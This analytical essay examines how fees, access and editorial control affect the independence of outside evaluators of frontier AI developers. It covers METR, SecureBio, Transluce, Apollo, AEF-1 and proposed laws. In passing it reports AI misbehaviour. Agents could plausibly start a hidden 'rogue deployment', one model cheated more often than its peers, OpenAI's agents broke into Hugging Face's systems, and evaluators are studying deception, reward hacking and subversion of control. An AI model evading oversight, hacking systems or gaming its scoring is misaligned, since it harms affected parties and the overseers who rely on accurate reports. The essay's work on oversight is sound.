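METR can afford to turn fees down. CNBC (2026) reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. But it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which donations can't buy. METR also uses a significant number of free tokens for general research and engineering as well as evaluations, and the older post says several developers provided free access even when no evaluation was under way. A developer that took offence could therefore slow down work unrelated to its own models. METR also hires people who might otherwise work for the developers, which makes career ties hard to avoid.

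Some critics think these ties go deeper. According to the French technology site Clubic, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doesn't consider METR truly independent of Anthropic because both have links to the AI safety movement. METR's adverse reviews, such as METR (2026), which rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, only partly answer this criticism, because shared beliefs can also bias an evaluator towards alarm. METR's November finding went somewhat further than Anthropic's public report, which had already said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but it also supported the case for slower development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in September.

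### What METR left out

The best evidence about how evaluators depend on developers for access comes from METR's own admissions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it highly robust.

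METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public version. The companies had no right to approve that version, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments.

METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, but admitted to several compromises:

- Any company could leave without anyone being told, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report.
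- METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting details that supported its main claims disappeared without a note.
- It had a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

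METR attributes both the silent exit and the high bar to its need for good working relationships with companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

The silent exit worries me less for the four companies in the report than for any that might have left.

Suppose ten companies join such a review and four of them have a serious problem. If two of those four leave once they expect an unfavorable result, the published report would cover eight companies, and the share with the problem would be 25% instead of 40%. METR named four participants, and readers can't tell whether any others joined and left.

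Dropping a claim that an evaluator can't defend is ordinary good editing, but METR's account doesn't show whether it demanded stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. A regulator worried about the whole industry loses little without the missing comparisons, but the hospital in the invented case would have wanted them because it has to choose a model.

A commenter on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in May. By the autumn, developers had publicly promised to bring in evaluators and only a few organisations could do the work, so evaluators may have gained some leverage.

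The next evaluation did not have these better publication terms. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. Tom's Guide reports that when METR later evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. OpenAI did let METR publish the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than comparable public models, so a right of approval doesn't always lead to suppression. However, only the earlier drafts could show whether METR first stated this finding more harshly.

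### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to investigate. METR took no payment for this either.

The researchers were to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they ended up spending six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, their report would have been honest but based on incomplete records, and a right to publish would not have fixed that.

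Even six days was little time for the amount of material. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

OpenAI redacted non-public information and commented on the draft report. METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, but said that, apart from the redactions, it had lost nothing important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

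An evaluator with no stake in future work at OpenAI might still soften a report so that the next company to have an accident will call for help. This concern is reasonable, but it affects the text in the same way as fear of losing one's own access. Edits to emphasis and tone are also hard to assess from outside, because they can change the overall impression while leaving every fact in place.

### Evaluators on the developer's budget

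OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath led to the best-known dispute about developer funding. Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced this benchmark of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. It did not reveal that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until December, around the time OpenAI announced a high score for its model o3. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about its role.

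Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Epoch also withheld the solutions to a separate set of problems so that it could check scores independently. When it tested the released version of o3 in 2025, it reported a score of about 10%, while OpenAI had announced more than 25%. Epoch said OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different version of the model or a different selection of problems.

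The evaluator published an unflattering result about its funder, and nobody has shown that the money changed a score. The harm came from the terms attached to the money, which kept readers of the first results from taking the funding into account and contributors from deciding whether they wanted to work for OpenAI. The held-back solutions make it harder for a model to score well by learning the answers, but they don't affect the funder's influence over what kind of benchmark gets built.

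Anthropic said from the start that it was paying Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, does the work. CNBC quotes Anthropic as saying it would fund Accenture's contribution directly "given the importance and urgency of this work". Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies have a joint group, and in a public letter, evaluators ask embedded evaluators to avoid additional business of that kind.

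Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic sees a tension between that rule and the direct payment. Whether Accenture breaks the rule depends on what counts as dependence. By DeAngelo's reasoning about auditors, a huge consulting firm has little reason to risk its reputation for one client's fee. But an adverse report could also hurt the joint business, and the managers at Faculty may care far more about this one contract than Accenture's shareholders do.

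Accenture's role was still being worked out when Anthropic announced it, and the companies had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. No conclusions have been published so far, so the arrangement is not yet evidence of how much a fee matters.

### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

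The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. According to one source, they discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, or barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Both remedies would have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator while a colleague is watching. An evaluator that can work for only one developer at a time loses the chance to compare companies and depends more on each developer.

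Both companies disputed the impression that they wanted to control the reports. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

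These answers don't really contradict Reuters' sources. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent, and another source said that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. Where the overlap is large, the right to protect secrets gives the developer much control over what the evaluator publishes.

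METR's November assessment is an example of a large overlap between what an evaluator wants to explain and what a developer wants to hide. METR wanted to explain how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and Anthropic most wanted to hide the reasons for that speed from competitors. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that could accelerate other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others a roadmap and so increase the risk that METR was worried about.

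That argument is plausible, but it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity a few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR explained why the loss matters. She argued that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for anyone to audit a company against settled standards. If she is right, other researchers need to see the evidence to develop such standards, and a trusted evaluator's verdict can't replace it.

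Still, private access allowed METR to correct the public record. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it said that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

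### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR had become an embedded evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

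Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic may also share details of model architecture after an internal review if there is a strong enough reason. Clubic also reports that METR's other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on separate projects, can't see the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents METR colleagues outside the team from checking the team's reasoning against the evidence.

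Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with the access Anthropic chooses | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Much as in the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after that review.

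An evaluator moves up by showing that it can keep secrets and has the skills and resources for the work. These requirements are sensible, but they also mean that Anthropic approves an evaluator's early reports and then decides whether to promote it. This gives newcomers a reason to be agreeable, whether or not Anthropic wants that. It also partly reverses the usual suspicion of evaluators who have worked with a developer for a long time, because veterans have more freedom to publish than newcomers. Readers should therefore check which tier an evaluator was in when it wrote a report, and give a reassuring report from the first tier less weight than the same report from the third.

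Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR and entered the arrangement voluntarily.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said the four would get "deep access" to internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

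Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has given the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will document the pilot's conditions using AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators.

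Transluce controls its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction could keep important findings from the public. In September, Apollo Research argued for embedded evaluators partly on the grounds that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report, so somebody besides the company's managers will see any such findings.

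Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will work within OpenAI and study whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

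The confirmation rule keeps rumours out of the reports. It also lets OpenAI hold back an employee's account of a problem that left no written trace, although the public would be told that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring was only preliminarily agreed.

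Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. This looks a lot like contract work to thezvi, who also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Of the four assessors, METR and Transluce work unpaid, but it is unclear whether OpenAI pays Goodfire or Apollo a fee.

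Critics said the assessors still had less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that their scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system (HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026, a copy of an NPR report). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Thezvi added that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

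OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally.

The critics are right that the pilots don't match Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, and it accepted "scoped rules of access" seven weeks later. But OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so Altman could still keep his promise.

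OpenAI's employees may also be reluctant to talk freely to evaluators. In October, the company fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, an evaluator may learn very little from interviewing them, even with permission.

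### Payment, access or control of the text

In the reports published so far, access seems to have had more influence than payment, which has not visibly changed a verdict. METR says its need for good relationships affected how it designed its industry review and which redactions it resisted. At OpenAI, the missing transcripts would have limited the Hugging Face investigation no matter what the researchers were free to publish. Control over publication has most clearly affected the evidence readers see. Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions.

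That ranking could easily be wrong, because most of the published reports come from METR, which never takes a fee, so we can't tell from its record how a fee would have affected its work. METR also discloses its compromises in unusual detail, which is partly why access dependence is well documented. A paid evaluator that made the same compromises without disclosing them would appear less compromised than METR.

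The three influences are also hard to separate. Even if each had only two settings (a fee or none, deep or narrow access, approval by the developer or freedom to publish), there would be eight combinations. METR receives no fee for its work inside Anthropic and has deep access and considerable freedom to publish. It also received no fee for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had narrower access and OpenAI had a right of approval. Accenture receives a fee and, for now, has limited access. None of the cases clearly combines a fee with deep access and freedom to publish, so readers can't use them to judge whether a fee still matters when the other terms are good.

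Payment might also influence a report through the other contract terms. An evaluator that needs the contract has less power to insist on publishing freely, so it may accept the developer's right to approve its report, and the report could suffer. Anthropic explains its tiers differently, saying that newer partners have to earn its trust. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is also in the first tier, fits that explanation, but one case is hardly enough to rule out the influence of money.

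Heavy redaction can be a sign of deep access as well as of a secretive developer, because an evaluator that sees more secrets has more for the developer to remove. Counting redactions therefore won't settle the matter either. Suppose one evaluator sees 10 pieces of evidence, all public, and publishes all 10, while another sees 40 and has to leave out 25. The second report omits more than 60% of what the evaluator saw, but it gives readers 15 pieces of evidence instead of 10.

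A better test of how payment affects evaluators would give two of them the same transcripts from the same model, pay only one, and compare their drafts as well as their published reports. OpenAI's pilots put four evaluators inside one company at about the same time, but each has a different subject, so even large differences between their reports will be weak evidence about the effect of the terms they worked under.

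## Rules and funding schemes meant to protect independence

OpenAI negotiated separate terms with each of its four assessors. A standard or a law could settle some of those terms in advance, so that an evaluator with little bargaining power wouldn't have to negotiate for them alone. But most rules address only one of the ways payment can lead to error. A ban on editing reports prevents some suppression, but a developer could still hire three evaluators and cite only the most favourable one, and an evaluator could still favour its client without noticing.

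### AEF-1 in practice

Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist on working conditions and conflicts of interest.

An evaluator can follow AEF-1 and still take the developer's money. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments unpaid. It tells readers whether it was paid, and no payment depends on the results. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports. The developer sees each report before publication and can point out confidential information for redaction, but can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

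A developer that keeps to these terms can't suppress much. But it can still hire a different evaluator after a critical report, which gives the evaluator some reason to soften its draft. The terms also can't correct a biased judgement that the evaluator sincerely believes.

Some of SecureBio's own rules make it harder for a developer to learn its tests over many versions. It keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tune a model to particular questions.

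### Four days with Astra

The 20-day guideline comes from AEF-1. SecureBio had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra, and NPR reports that its disclosure under the standard also said it had reduced the scope of its assessment. It had slightly longer with the earlier GPT-5.5, which it could test from 2 to 9 April 2026, a period with six weekdays. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but SecureBio got less than a third of the recommended time in both.

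The GPT-5.5 report shows other ways access can be incomplete. SecureBio asks for models without safety filters or safety training. OpenAI had switched off its filter for biological content, but the model still often refused tasks in a protein design test, so SecureBio could conclude little from it. Three specialists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand. SecureBio says in its report that it did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.

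Disclosure can't give an evaluator more time, but it helps readers see which findings to treat with care. A short evaluation weakens a reassuring finding much more than an alarming one, because an evaluator that finds no danger in four days might have found one in 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

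### Ties that the checklist misses

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes. One checklist question is whether anyone on the evaluation currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no.

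Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, while the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. METR apparently disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same document, but a reader who relied on the checklist would miss them.

Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. *PNAS*, a general science journal, counts interests from the 48 months before submission. A similar question in AEF-1 would burden evaluators very little, because they would have to disclose past jobs but would not be excluded for them.

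AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar control by a rival developer. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the work because of it. Bak-Coleman notes that it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's influence would push an evaluator to overstate risk, so a reader who adds a few points of risk to every conflicted report would sometimes make the error worse.

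Two American heart associations have a sensible compromise for the experts who write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An evaluator could similarly let a specialist with a conflict of interest help design the tests while someone else writes the conclusions.

A checklist can do little about an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Nearly every evaluator would like access to the next version, so disclosing that wish would not help readers tell one evaluator from another.

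### The evaluators' open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from 18 September with more than 100 signatories, addresses developers that bring evaluators inside. It says AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic seems hard to reconcile with the second condition. A flat fee from the developer would satisfy all three conditions.

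The letter allows redactions only for a limited time and only to protect a short list of interests, such as intellectual property, customers' data and public safety. It also calls for direct communication with the company's board. These conditions make findings harder to suppress, because a manager would have to hide them from the directors too.

The letter also calls for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report, a less noticed condition that may matter more. In DeAngelo's account of auditing, auditors are tempted to hide problems because of the income they still expect from the client. If a developer had irrevocably paid for evaluations of the next four versions, an adverse report on the first would put no income at risk until the fifth. However, the letter doesn't say who should provide such funding, and a long commitment to one evaluator also reduces its incentive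 to work hard.

Under the letter's proposal, the developer would still choose its evaluators. It would embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree, which would make it harder to present one favourable verdict as the consensus. But if every evaluator it chooses has a reputation for leniency, publishing all their reports doesn't remove the selection bias.

People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed the letter, and evaluators like these would gain from better access and safer funding. Academics with less obvious interests in it also signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan.

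### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is about the quality of tests. It doesn't cover fees, the choice of evaluator or control of publication, so it doesn't address suppression or selection.

OpenAI's advice can still limit unconscious bias. An evaluator who wants good news may stop probing too early, and OpenAI recommends that reports say when a model was still improving as the testing budget ran out. Readers who know this will treat the score as a minimum. In one cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

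OpenAI also separates two kinds of test that an evaluator needs when it follows a system across versions. To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and either use the same supporting software for all of them or choose a fixed set in advance. To find out what a model can do, it should use the strongest setup it can build. A report needs the fixed test to properly support a change judgement and the stronger one to support a level judgement.

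OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its software for coding agents. This probably makes tests of dangerous capabilities stricter, because a more capable model looks riskier. But evaluators who all rely on the developer's guidance may also share its blind spots and so overlap more with each other.

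### Cooling-off periods and standard terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* covers the selection of evaluators and the movement of staff. Its proposals include compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms of engagement, which are meant to stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. If every auditor works under the same terms, a developer can't reward one for accepting a veto, though it could still choose the most lenient one.

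The paper also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction. If half of what someone knows about a system becomes obsolete with each version, as in the earlier invented example, a former developer employee who has to wait two versions before becoming an auditor will have only a quarter of that knowledge left. Making evaluators wait before they can join the developer wastes none of that knowledge, and it makes a job offer less useful as a reward for a favorable report. It might also discourage good people from becoming evaluators, since developers are the obvious place to work next.

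Another recommendation is that findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. This would stop a developer from relying on an old passing result, but it would also give the evaluator more renewals to hope for.

The paper calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write it, so some evaluators themselves think current payment models need to change.

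### Licensed verifiers

Several American laws and bills would give private evaluators an official role. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the main ones:

- The federal FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed "independent verification organisations". These would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers.
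- Connecticut passed a law in the spring that creates a pilot scheme lasting several years. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.
- California's SB 813 offered developers a shield from liability for harm if they met the standards of a private body that the state attorney general had accredited. AI Frontiers says that the bill failed this session, but at least one news report in September said that it had become law.

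Under these schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its own verifier. AI Frontiers calls this the main flaw, for much the same reasons as the economists who studied rating agencies.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) defend the federal bill in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. They point out that the public knows about this summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution could have discovered them. Licensed verifiers would also build expertise outside the developers. Both writers have a stake in the idea because Hadfield developed the theory behind it and Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that turned a version of it into model legislation.

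A licence can improve a verifier's incentives if somebody checks its work. Following DeAngelo's reasoning again, suppose a verifier has four clients, each worth 80 in expected future profits (an invented figure). Reporting a problem loses one client and costs 80. Hiding it risks losing all four, worth 320 in total, so with a 20% chance of exposure, hiding costs 64 on average, less than reporting. If the regulator rechecks enough verdicts to raise the chance of exposure to 30%, and withdraws the licence of any verifier it catches, hiding costs 96 on average, more than reporting. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could do this, with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the US audit regulator.

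A certificate that limits liability works against independence because it makes a pass more valuable to the developer. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a rating agency is more tempted to inflate a rating when the client will pay more for it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A liability shield based on a verdict the developer paid for would carry that risk.

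### The European code and the White House accord

According to NPR, the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that the Act's voluntary Code of Practice specifies situations in which developers need an independent assessment. The Code also calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't explain what that means in practice. If an evaluator gets four days to work, it and the developer could therefore disagree about whether the developer has complied.

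The accord that executives of six large American technology companies signed at the White House in September is even vaguer, and includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has settled how to fund these evaluators, how much access they will get or whom they will report to. A developer could apparently keep the pledge with an evaluator that it chose and paid, and whose reports it had the right to edit. The accord is also voluntary, so it doesn't reliably close any of the three routes on its own.

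### Who else could pay

Other sources of money would remove the evaluator's dependence on a fee from the developer, but each brings a dependence of its own.

| Scheme | What it prevents | What it leaves open | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that picks and pays the evaluator | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Redactions and poor access | On the fund and its contributors |
| Regulator assigns the evaluator | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Side payments and job offers | On the regulator's skill and politics |
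| Government institute | Pressure through fees | Withheld versions | On ministers and voluntary access |
| Donations | Pressure through fees | Poor access, and leaning towards donors' views | On a few donors |
| Insurer that pays for harm | Careless reassurance about losses it would bear | Neglect of harm beyond its cover | On the insurer's finances |

#### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. That would be about $10–50 million per company on their 2025 figures. A few such contributions would exceed the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

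The proposal would also require an assessor that worked with only one company to rotate off that company after a set period. An evaluator in its last term has no contract renewal to protect. However, evidence from company auditing is mixed on whether rotation improves quality, and AI has only a handful of specialised evaluators.

Because a company's contribution depends on its spending, an adverse report wouldn't directly change what it pays. But if contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the fund's assessors can stop paying, and with five equal contributors the fund would lose 20% of its budget. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, which would give an industry body influence over the fund's early rules.

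The fund would also maintain a list of approved methods, which could raise the quality of weak evaluators but would increase the overlap between the good ones. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an online proposal, argues that no single funder should be decisive for any evaluator and that companies should not hold board seats. It also proposes that outsiders run every benchmark a developer cites in a model release, which would make it harder for the developer to publish only the flattering scores.

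#### Assignment by a regulator

A regulator could assign evaluators even if developers kept paying for them. The Gujarat experiment can't show how much this would achieve without the other changes, but a developer couldn't replace a strict evaluator with one of its own choosing.

Pollution auditors are mostly interchangeable, but an expert in viruses can't take over a cybersecurity evaluation. If only two evaluators have the skills to assess a particular risk, the developer already knows it will get one of them. The regulator would also need enough expertise to recognize when an evaluator lacks the skills for an evaluation. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby over who gets onto the list.

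#### Government evaluators

A publicly funded institute can publish unfavorable results without losing a client. However, the UK institute needed Anthropic's consent to test Mythos 5.1 and didn't get it. A government would have to combine public funding with a legal right of access to solve that problem.

Governments also have reasons to prefer certain evaluation results. CNBC reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and was unwilling to impede an industry that drives the economy and the stock market. An evaluator whose budget depends on such a government might hesitate to call a leading domestic model dangerous. A government that wanted an excuse to keep out a foreign model could press its evaluator to call it dangerous.

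#### Donors

Philanthropy has paid for much of the work so far and lets METR refuse fees. Koivula and Tlaie call this funding unpredictable and too small to support a field that can grow. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects to the donors themselves, arguing that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires, their foundations and staff who move between organisations.

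His later post adds that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $10 million and holds $2 billion of shares in the developer (both figures are invented). If a damning report cut the share price by 1%, the donor would lose $20 million, twice the size of the gift. A donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might instead hope for a damning report. The evaluator can know what either donor would like without being told, so evaluators should disclose their main donors' holdings as well as their names.

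These ties don't show that any verdict was wrong, and a donor has less direct power than a developer. If one foundation withdraws, the evaluator can look for another, but only the developer can grant access to its unreleased model.

#### Insurers

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk must pay for the resulting harm, so it has a financial reason to want an accurate evaluation. This would bring the payer's interest closer to the reader's than any of the other schemes would.

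But the insurer only cares about losses up to the limit of its cover. Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of insurance, and there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would cause $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is $1 million. It would have little reason to pay for a deep evaluation of the risk that worries people most.

Competition among insurers could also bring back selection. If three honest insurers estimate the risk and the developer buys the cheapest policy, the developer will tend to choose the insurer that underestimated the risk the most. Car insurers can learn from thousands of claims to correct for this, but catastrophes are too rare for insurers to do the same.

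Freedman and Hadfield say that insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, so they would need evaluators before they could replace anyone's judgement. Koivula and Tlaie think insurers could help by charging less to companies that undergo credible assessments, but only if the law clearly assigns liability for harm from AI.

### The case for letting developers pay

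Embedded work needs skilled people for months at a time, and developers can afford to pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". Listed companies pay for their own financial audits, and few people conclude that those audits are worthless. It also seems fair that the company that creates a risk should pay to have it examined, rather than taxpayers or charities.

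Extra money can pay for more specialists and better tests, but it can't by itself fix the problem SecureBio had with Astra, which was too little time with the model. A developer that offers a generous fee and four days of access could get a more informative evaluation for the same fee by starting earlier.

A complete ban on developer payment would favour evaluators who already have rich donors or a government behind them. That could exclude newcomers with different views and increase the overlap between the remaining evaluators. Under SecureBio's approach, the developer may cover costs but can't tie payment to the result or remove unfavourable findings. This preserves the funding and removes some of its influence, but the developer can still choose a different evaluator for the next version.
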